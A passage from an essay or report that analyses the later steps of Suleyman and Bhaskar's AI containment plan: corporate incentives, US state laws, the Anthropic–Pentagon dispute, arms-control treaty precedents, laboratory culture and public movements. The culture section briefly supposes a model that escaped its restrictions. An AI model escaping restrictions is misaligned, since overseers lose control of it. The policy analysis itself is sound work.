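A company bears most of the cost of caution and receives little of the benefit. If it spent six months testing whether a new model helps people make pathogens, it would pay for the tests, earn nothing from the model in the meantime, and perhaps lose customers to a competitor that skipped the tests. People who might otherwise have died in an outbreak would get most of the benefit without paying the company for it.

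Profit does encourage some kinds of control. Albergotti (2025), in *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge*, argues that Microsoft's customers would be happy with average intelligence if it came with superhuman reliability. A company that sells to banks and hospitals has a strong incentive to build models that follow instructions. It has much less incentive to protect people who never buy its product, who would make up most of the deaths in an engineered pandemic.

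Suleyman spent much of his decade at DeepMind and Google trying to create outside oversight. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, the founders made an ethics and safety board a condition of the sale. They later tried to turn DeepMind into a "global interest company" with a legal duty to consider everyone its decisions affected. It would have been a company limited by guarantee, a British legal form, used by many charities, that has no shareholders. Its charter would have included an ethics and safety mission, and it could have spent much of its income on scientific and social projects.

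In March 2019 Google also announced an external council to advise it on sensitive technologies. Suleyman told 80,000 Hours that it had taken two years to set up and had nine members. The members could not block a technology and depended on what Google and DeepMind chose to show them. One member was Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Critics objected to her past remarks about gay and transgender people, and more than 2,000 Google employees signed a petition to remove her. Other members began to resign, and Google dissolved the council nine days after announcing it.

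Suleyman says this gave Google's parent company, Alphabet, "cold feet" about the global interest company, and Alphabet eventually absorbed DeepMind fully into Google. This is only his account, and Alphabet also had an obvious financial reason to keep control of one of the world's best AI laboratories.

Suleyman blames "cancel culture" for the council's collapse. The episode does show that representing the public is difficult, since any representative board will include people whose views some staff find offensive. But the row could end the council only because Google was free to drop it. The ethics board had a similar weakness, because the founders who had insisted on it now worked for Google. The global interest company would have had stronger legal protection, but Alphabet would have had to agree to create it.

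In 2023 Suleyman told Axios that he and his peers had set up public benefit corporations to experiment with incentives and governance. Inflection was one of these companies, whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. In Delaware, where many American companies incorporate, only shareholders can sue if the directors neglect that purpose, so enforcement depends on the people who stand to profit. The structure also could not keep Inflection's staff from leaving for Microsoft, an ordinary corporation, within seven months of the book's publication.

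These failures are stronger evidence for Suleyman's diagnosis of companies than for his remedy. A company's promise to put safety before profit is weak unless someone outside the company can enforce it. When Wiblin asked what laboratories could realistically do next to involve the public, Suleyman replied, "Well, I'm really stuck." He added that regulation was "the way that this is going to really change".

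### Governments

Suleyman wants democratic governments to "get way more involved" by building technology again, setting standards and developing their own expertise. A government that depends on companies to explain their products will struggle to notice when the explanation is wrong. Britain made a start in November 2023 by setting up an institute whose own researchers test advanced models.

He also wants governments to license powerful AI, as they license aircraft. He told Axios in 2023 that he would rather act too early and slow some innovation than act too late. But he said that companies would be "welcoming government in" when models were 100 times larger than the frontier models of the day. He expected Inflection to reach that size within 18 months, which would have made licensing due by about March 2025.

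American states have passed weaker laws instead. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. It also protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers large frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. It will require them to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to *New York RAISE Act*, a November 2026 report by the news site The Paypers. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation, at most 0.2 per cent of a covered company's annual revenue.

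Neither law requires a developer to get permission before releasing a model. An aircraft manufacturer has to satisfy a regulator that a new design is safe before it can carry passengers, but an AI developer in California decides for itself whether a model is safe enough, publishes how it makes such decisions, and reports serious incidents afterwards. These incident reports do advance another of Suleyman's proposals, that governments keep a record of the harm technology does. Aviation regulators wrote many of their standards after investigating crashes, and AI regulators would need similar evidence before they could decide what a licence should require.

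A start-up may not be able to afford the lawyers and lengthy tests needed for a licence, but Microsoft can, so Suleyman again supports a rule that could protect his employer. But governments can already act without a licensing system, as the American government did with its June 2026 order to Anthropic. With licensing, companies would at least know in advance what they had to prove.

Suleyman also wants governments to protect workers by retraining them and, according to survival8, by shifting taxes from labour to capital. When a company replaces an employee with software, the government loses the taxes on that person's wages just when the person may need government support. Higher taxes on capital could replace some of the revenue. If governments also cut taxes on wages, companies would have less reason to automate work that people do equally well. However, investors can move capital abroad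 more easily than most workers can move, so if only one country raised taxes on capital, it might lose investment.

Retraining may be too slow. Lichtenberg reports that in December 2026 Suleyman predicted models would exceed human performance on "many, if not most" digital knowledge-work tasks by 2028. If he is right, an accountant who starts a two-year course for another desk job could finish it just as AI becomes better than people at that job too.

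All these proposals assume that the government wants limits. In its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, as The Next Web recounts in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026). The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk.

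Courts have disagreed about the government's response. In August 2026 a federal court in California ruled that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation, two to one. The majority accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026). Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, but the ruling still stood in mid-November.

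The ability to control a model after selling it is close to what Suleyman means by containment, and in this case the government treated it as a threat. The government's concern is serious, because an army cannot safely rely on a system that its supplier might alter or switch off, and voters cannot remove the head of an AI company as they can a president. But if companies must allow every use, little in these three steps would stop a government from abusing the technology. Suleyman's own employer, Microsoft, has used this kind of power. Dataconomy notes that the company disabled services used by Israel's Ministry of Defense after reports of mass surveillance of Palestinians.

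In the sixth step, Suleyman also asks a great deal of institutions that his book describes as failing. He wants governments to hire scarce experts, license AI, overhaul taxes and retrain workers, though he says they already face declining trust, entrenched inequality and polarised politics. He also dismisses faith in regulation as "the classic pessimism-averse answer", a passage Business Monthly quotes in *Mustafa Suleyman’s The Next Wave Explores How To Contain AI*.

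Suleyman could answer that rebuilding the state is the cure for its weakness, and that answer is reasonable for some of the work. A government can hire a few hundred model testers without first restoring public trust. But a new tax system needs the political agreement that he says is missing.

The US government has lacked the will to restrain AI more than the power to do so. Its June order to Anthropic showed that power. But Herrera reports that in September 2026, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined a plan to slow AI development, President Trump called the doomsday scenarios exaggerated and blamed "negative forces". Companies may need the government's consent to slow down together, since AI executives have suggested that a coordinated slowdown would otherwise break antitrust law.

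## Steps seven to ten: treaties, culture, public movements and coherence

One country's licensing rules don't bind developers in other countries, so Suleyman's seventh step is for governments to agree on rules across borders. The last three steps concern the habits of scientists and engineers, public pressure, and how well all the measures fit together.

### Alliances

Suleyman calls for "our generation's equivalent of the nuclear treaty", a line Mitcham and Fuchs quote in Issues in Science and Technology. Suleyman and Bhaskar write that "there is no path to technological safety without working with your adversaries." They would begin with an AI Audit Authority, an international body that would not itself regulate, build or control AI.

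Rival governments could probably accept inspectors more easily than orders. But the inspectors would need access to laboratories in both the United States and China, and somebody else would have to act on their findings. Similarly, the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, can report a violation to the UN Security Council but cannot punish it.

Suleyman was more sceptical of the nuclear model in *The AI Power Paradox*, a Foreign Affairs essay published weeks before the book. Bremmer and Suleyman (2023) wrote that the comparison "looks ever more out of date", because AI is far easier to copy than a bomb and private companies control it. They proposed three institutions instead. A scientific panel would establish the facts, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does. The United States and China would let a third party monitor chips and data centres. A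 Geotechnology Stability Board, modelled on the body that watches for global financial crises, would respond to emergencies and could have dangerous open models taken down. Companies would sign agreements alongside states.

Suleyman said in an interview for Roland Berger's *AI and society* that no element of containment has "obvious precedents". That may be true of containing a whole general-purpose technology, but governments have limited particular weapons and chemicals several times.

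| Treaty | What it limits | How breaches come to light | Who gains by cheating | Substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons (1995) | Using or transferring lasers designed to blind | No inspections; injuries would be the main evidence | An army, slightly | Ordinary weapons |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (in force 1970) | The spread of nuclear weapons to more states | Inspectors, satellites and spies | A state, enormously | A nuclear-armed ally's protection |
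| Montreal Protocol (1987) | Making and consuming chemicals that destroy ozone | National reports and measurements of the air | A manufacturer, modestly | Other refrigerants and propellants |
| Biological Weapons Convention (in force 1975) | Developing, making and stockpiling biological weapons | No inspections; defectors, spies and outbreaks | A state, or now perhaps a small group | For states, nuclear and conventional weapons |

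The negotiators of the laser protocol faced a version of the omni-use problem, because armies already relied on lasers to measure distances and aim weapons. As *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (Doswald-Beck, 1996) describes, they banned only lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness, including those with other combat functions. Ten states wanted to ban production too, but four objected that this would require verification, and the negotiators left it out. The Federation of American Scientists points out that the protocol doesn't prevent development or stockpiling either.

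Human Rights Watch's *HRW Questions US Laser Programs Blinding Laser Weapon Ban Becomes International Law* (1998) reports that the Pentagon cancelled several blinding-laser programmes. The group still feared that armies would use "dazzlers", lasers meant to produce glare, to blind people intentionally. A treaty like the blinding-laser ban could forbid a narrow use of AI, such as letting a model launch nuclear weapons. It would not cover a general-purpose model, which nobody designs specifically to cause harm.

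Nuclear weapons offer a state a far greater advantage, yet they have spread less than many people expected. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, and nine have them today. Suleyman and Bhaskar credit a deliberate policy by the nuclear powers, along with the difficulty and cost of making the weapons. But the Non-Proliferation Treaty did much more to limit the number of owners than the number of weapons. In 1986 the world had roughly 70,000 warheads, nearly all American or Soviet. Inspections also failed to detect the secret work on a bomb that Iraq, a member of the treaty, did at undeclared sites in the 1980s.

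Like uranium enrichment, a large AI training run needs scarce equipment, a big building and a lot of electricity, all of which inspectors can look for. But anyone who has a finished model's weights can copy them onto a drive and carry them across a border.

The Montreal Protocol has been the most successful of the four treaties. A few companies made most of the chemicals it banned, and they could earn money from the replacements. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one of them, CFC-11, were rising. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, where factories had been using CFC-11 to make insulating foam, and emissions had fallen back by 2019. Frontier AI also has few producers, but nobody sells a safe substitute for general capability. The specialised systems that Suleyman proposed in 2025 come closest, but companies are unlikely to switch unless these systems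 earn them as much.

The Biological Weapons Convention already applies to synthetic biology, and it is a discouraging precedent. The Soviet Union signed it in 1972 and then secretly expanded its weapons programme. Western governments learned the programme's scale mainly from defectors. The same equipment can grow microbes for vaccines or for weapons, so inspectors cannot infer much from it alone. Ryan (2026) recounts in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* that the United States rejected a draft verification system in 2001 after a decade of work, and sees this as a reason to start designing verification for AI early. The convention also relies on governments to police their own citizens, whereas the attacker Suleyman describes may be working alone in a garage.

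Countries are most tempted to cheat on a treaty when cheating brings a large advantage and is hard to detect. Training a frontier model brings a large advantage but is fairly visible, so something like nuclear inspection could work for as long as training needs huge data centres. Copied models and engineered viruses are dangerous and easy to hide, so a treaty would help mainly by getting every country to require the same DNA screening and the same safeguards before a model is released.

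### The case for borrowing from nuclear arms control

McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, argues that governments can borrow several ideas from nuclear arms control without copying the whole system. A treaty could stigmatize the most dangerous uses of AI, like the "nuclear taboo" that makes it shameful for governments to consider the bomb. Governments could license risky systems and track AI training chips as they track weapons-grade uranium. Experts could help write the rules, as nuclear scientists did.

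He also revives a Cold War idea called graduated reciprocation in tension reduction, in which one government takes a cautious step on its own and keeps trying to persuade its rivals to match it. McNamara thinks the European Union is the most likely to start, because it lags behind in AI and cares less about military advantage. The EU would therefore give up little by showing restraint, but its gesture would also be less reassuring to Washington and Beijing, which mostly worry about each other.

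Critics of the nuclear analogy say it distracts from designing rules that suit AI. McNamara himself acknowledges several of its limits. Governments own nuclear weapons, but companies develop most AI and employ many of the experts who would advise on the rules. AI also has many purposes, where nuclear weapons have one, so governments would struggle to agree on which dangers to tackle first. Some experts also doubt that AI threatens human existence, and if they are right, nuclear-style controls would be excessive.

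Most of these objections apply to a treaty on AI in general. They are weaker against a treaty limited to the largest training runs, which involve few companies and traceable equipment. A more serious difficulty is how long treaties take. The Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force about 25 years after the first atomic bombs, and Suleyman expects AI to outperform people at most digital desk work by 2028.

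### Diplomacy and treaty drafts

By early 2026, governments had set up places to discuss AI but had agreed on few limits to it. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) describes two new United Nations bodies. One is a scientific panel whose 40 members the General Assembly appointed early in the year, and it closely resembles the panel that Bremmer and Suleyman wanted. The other is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum for governments, companies and others. Its first meeting after its launch was scheduled for July in Geneva. Neither body deals with military AI or can inspect laboratories.

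The United States rejected the Global Dialogue, arguing that centralised control would stifle innovation and help authoritarian governments. China has proposed its own body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. An AI Audit Authority without American support would have no right to enter the laboratories it most needed to inspect.

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the convention that produced the laser protocol. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate a new instrument on weapons that choose and attack targets without human intervention. Others replied that existing law was enough. The group holding the talks works by consensus, and its current mandate ends in 2026. Bruun and colleagues report long arguments over whether to describe the weapons as "lethal". China, Israel, Russia and the United States wanted to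 keep the word, while most states wanted to drop it. The laser negotiators had argued similarly over "specifically", because a single word can decide which weapons a ban covers.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed a smaller coalition in June 2026, of democracies that would coordinate regulation and share advanced chips. Ryan objects that a coalition cannot verify what happens outside it, and that an engineered virus would not stop at its borders. He wants a UN process that includes rivals and the developing countries most exposed to the danger. Amodei's coalition would be easier to form, and if it controlled the best chips, it could offer them to outsiders in return for inspections. Without such an offer, China would have little reason to cooperate.

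The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to stop anyone from building superintelligence, has proposed a much stricter treaty. Its *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* would ban training runs of more than 10<sup>24</sup> operations. GPT-4 took about 20 times that many in 2022, by outside estimates, so the limit would stop companies from training new frontier models. Countries would have 120 days to move every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s (worth about $500,000 in 2025) into declared sites. A new international agency would monitor the sites and could pause smaller training runs.

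This would detect violations far better than an audit body would, but it would halt much of the industry. MIRI believes that a single superintelligence could kill everyone, so the treaty would have to hold without exception, a standard no arms treaty has met. MIRI notes that India, Pakistan and Israel acquired nuclear weapons outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty and that North Korea did so after leaving it. Four exceptions in half a century is a respectable record for nuclear weapons, but it would not meet that standard.

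### Limits agreed among laboratories

Laboratories could also agree limits among themselves, but they would need a yardstick for how capable a model is.

One candidate is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model's prediction of the next word is, on average, as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely words. Lower scores are better, and anyone with access to the model can calculate them on an agreed set of documents.

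But predicting text is only part of what makes a model capable. Developers also use reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by attempting tasks and receiving a score. This can make a model much better at hacking or research without making it any better at predicting ordinary text. A company could therefore stay within a limit based on perplexity while building the capabilities the limit was supposed to delay.

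A broader set of tests might work better. But a laboratory that stays outside the agreement, or cheats, could still take the lead, as with any voluntary agreement.

### Culture

Laboratories can take the eighth step without waiting for a treaty. Suleyman and Bhaskar say that when a technology company discovers a risk or failure, it should first tell the wider world safely. They complain that the industry praises failure when a product flops but goes quiet about breaches of privacy or safety. They also want scientists to adopt something like the Hippocratic oath and to pause before they build or publish.

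Reporting failures openly can conflict with being cautious about what to publish, since a detailed account of how a model escaped its restrictions may help someone reproduce the failure. Computer security researchers usually tell the maker first and publish once the flaw has a fix. That works less well for open-weight models, because a fix does not reach copies people have already downloaded.

Aviation shows what makes people willing to report their mistakes. American pilots can report theirs to a confidential system that NASA runs, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for accidental violations that they report promptly. Independent investigators examine serious crashes. Pilots also want to learn from mistakes because their own safety is at stake.

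Biologists have tried a more collective form of restraint. In 1974 researchers voluntarily paused some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. The following February, around 140 academic scientists met at Asilomar in California to discuss how to proceed safely, according to the Los Angeles Review of Books' *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*. Hurlbut (2025), in *Taking responsibility*, argues that the meeting's real legacy was the idea that scientists should govern themselves, rather than any particular rule. AI companies would find this example hard to follow, because most of those biologists worked at universities before there was a biotechnology industry, so they lost some time and prestige by pausing but not billions of dollars.

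Even a company that wants to be candid cannot report a failure it has not noticed, so Suleyman's eighth step depends on the monitoring and audits in his second step.

### Movements

Suleyman's ninth step is public pressure on everyone responsible for the other measures. He rejects the common argument that "we" can fix technology because "we" build it. He writes that "there is no functional 'we' here", only scattered groups that often work against each other. He proposes building a functional "we" and suggests citizens' assemblies as a way to bring more people in.

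Mitcham and Fuchs, writing in Issues in Science and Technology, find that Suleyman uses "we" anyway, and that it can mean the book's two writers, AI researchers, scientists in general, the West or all of humanity. They doubt that any nation or international body could act as this "we". The objection is fair, because telling "us" to sign a treaty is no use until someone says which governments should sign and why they would.

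Who belongs to the "we" is also a question of power. The Center for Genetics and Society's *AI, Biotech, and the Race to Control the Future* complains that very rich technologists seem to think they should make the decisions as well as take the profits. Suleyman helped organise a 2015 conference on AI in Puerto Rico and spoke on a panel at another at Asilomar in 2017, but the book mentions neither conference.

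Movements can succeed without uniting humanity, as the campaign against blinding lasers showed. In January 1995 the American delegation was the only one to oppose a new protocol outright. The Red Cross had already sent governments a brochure whose cover showed soldiers blinded by gas in the First World War, and doctors, veterans and blind people's organisations joined its appeal. Human Rights Watch published details of American laser programmes in May, and 51 members of Congress wrote to the Secretary of Defense in July. On 1 September the Pentagon changed its policy, as Doswald-Beck recounts. But the campaigners had one simple demand and few people stood to lose money, whereas more than a billion people now use AI.

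Public pressure may also produce demands that Suleyman does not share. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which has not become law. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced development. Suleyman wants controlled development rather than a ban, and he set up Microsoft's superintelligence team, so the movement he called for could end up campaigning against his own laboratory.

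### Coherence

Suleyman thinks no single step is enough, because each depends on others. Auditors can expose a dangerous model, but only a government can order a company to withdraw it. Choke points give researchers time, but this helps only if they use it to make systems safer. His tenth step is to make the measures support each other instead of becoming what he calls "a gap-filled cacophony of competing programs".

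Layers of safeguards catch far more failures when their mistakes are independent. Suppose, using invented numbers, that safety tests, outside audits and a licensing authority each miss 10 per cent of dangerous failures. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss only 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1 per cent. If they all rely on the same flawed test, they miss mostly the same failures, and together they still miss nearly 10 per cent. If half of each layer's misses come from that shared flaw, the three together miss about 5 per cent, 50 times as many as independent layers would.

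Most of the ten steps depend on capable governments, which may be a weakness. States would have to fund much of the safety research, give auditors a legal right of entry, restrict chips, change company law, license developers and sign treaties. Public movements also usually succeed by getting a government to act. Only the steps on makers and culture could make much progress without the state. An American government that opposed regulation could therefore weaken most of the steps at once.

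Peter Khooshabeh and Robert Underwood, reviewing Suleyman and Bhaskar's book for Joint Force Quarterly, question this reliance on the nation-state. They argue that because states naturally compete, containment has to be international and may require states to give up some sovereignty. That would help with rivalry, but the states would have to agree to it first.

### Is the plan attainable?

Captain Brad Worley, who reviewed Suleyman and Bhaskar's book for the US Air Force's Air University, judges most if not all of the steps "largely unattainable" because of bureaucracy and cost, but still considers them a starting point for discussion. Joshua Huminski, in Diplomatic Courier, calls the steps generally sensible but sees very little chance of a global AI weapons convention. He suspects that limiting the damage may be the only kind of containment available.

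Worley's objection seems weaker on cost than on politics. Companies already spend enormous sums on AI, and DNA screening or a few hundred more inspectors would be cheap by comparison. Politics is a bigger obstacle, particularly for treaties and taxes. Worley also groups together steps that differ greatly in difficulty, since outside audits and incident reports already exist in some form while a global treaty does not.

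Suleyman has made it harder for himself to defend the plan on the grounds that partial success is still worth having, because he and Bremmer insist that AI's "governance can have no gaps" and that a single dangerous model could cause untold damage. If that were strictly true, a plan in which nine of the ten steps worked might be no better than one in which none did.

But closing some of the gaps still helps, even when one failure would be catastrophic. Suppose, again for illustration, that the chance of a catastrophe is 2 per cent a year. The chance of getting through 50 years without one is then about 36 per cent. Measures that halved the annual risk would raise it to about 61 per cent, even if they left many gaps. Measures that limit the damage, such as good masks and germ-killing lamps in hospitals, also work when other countries refuse to cooperate, because they protect people whoever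 released the virus.
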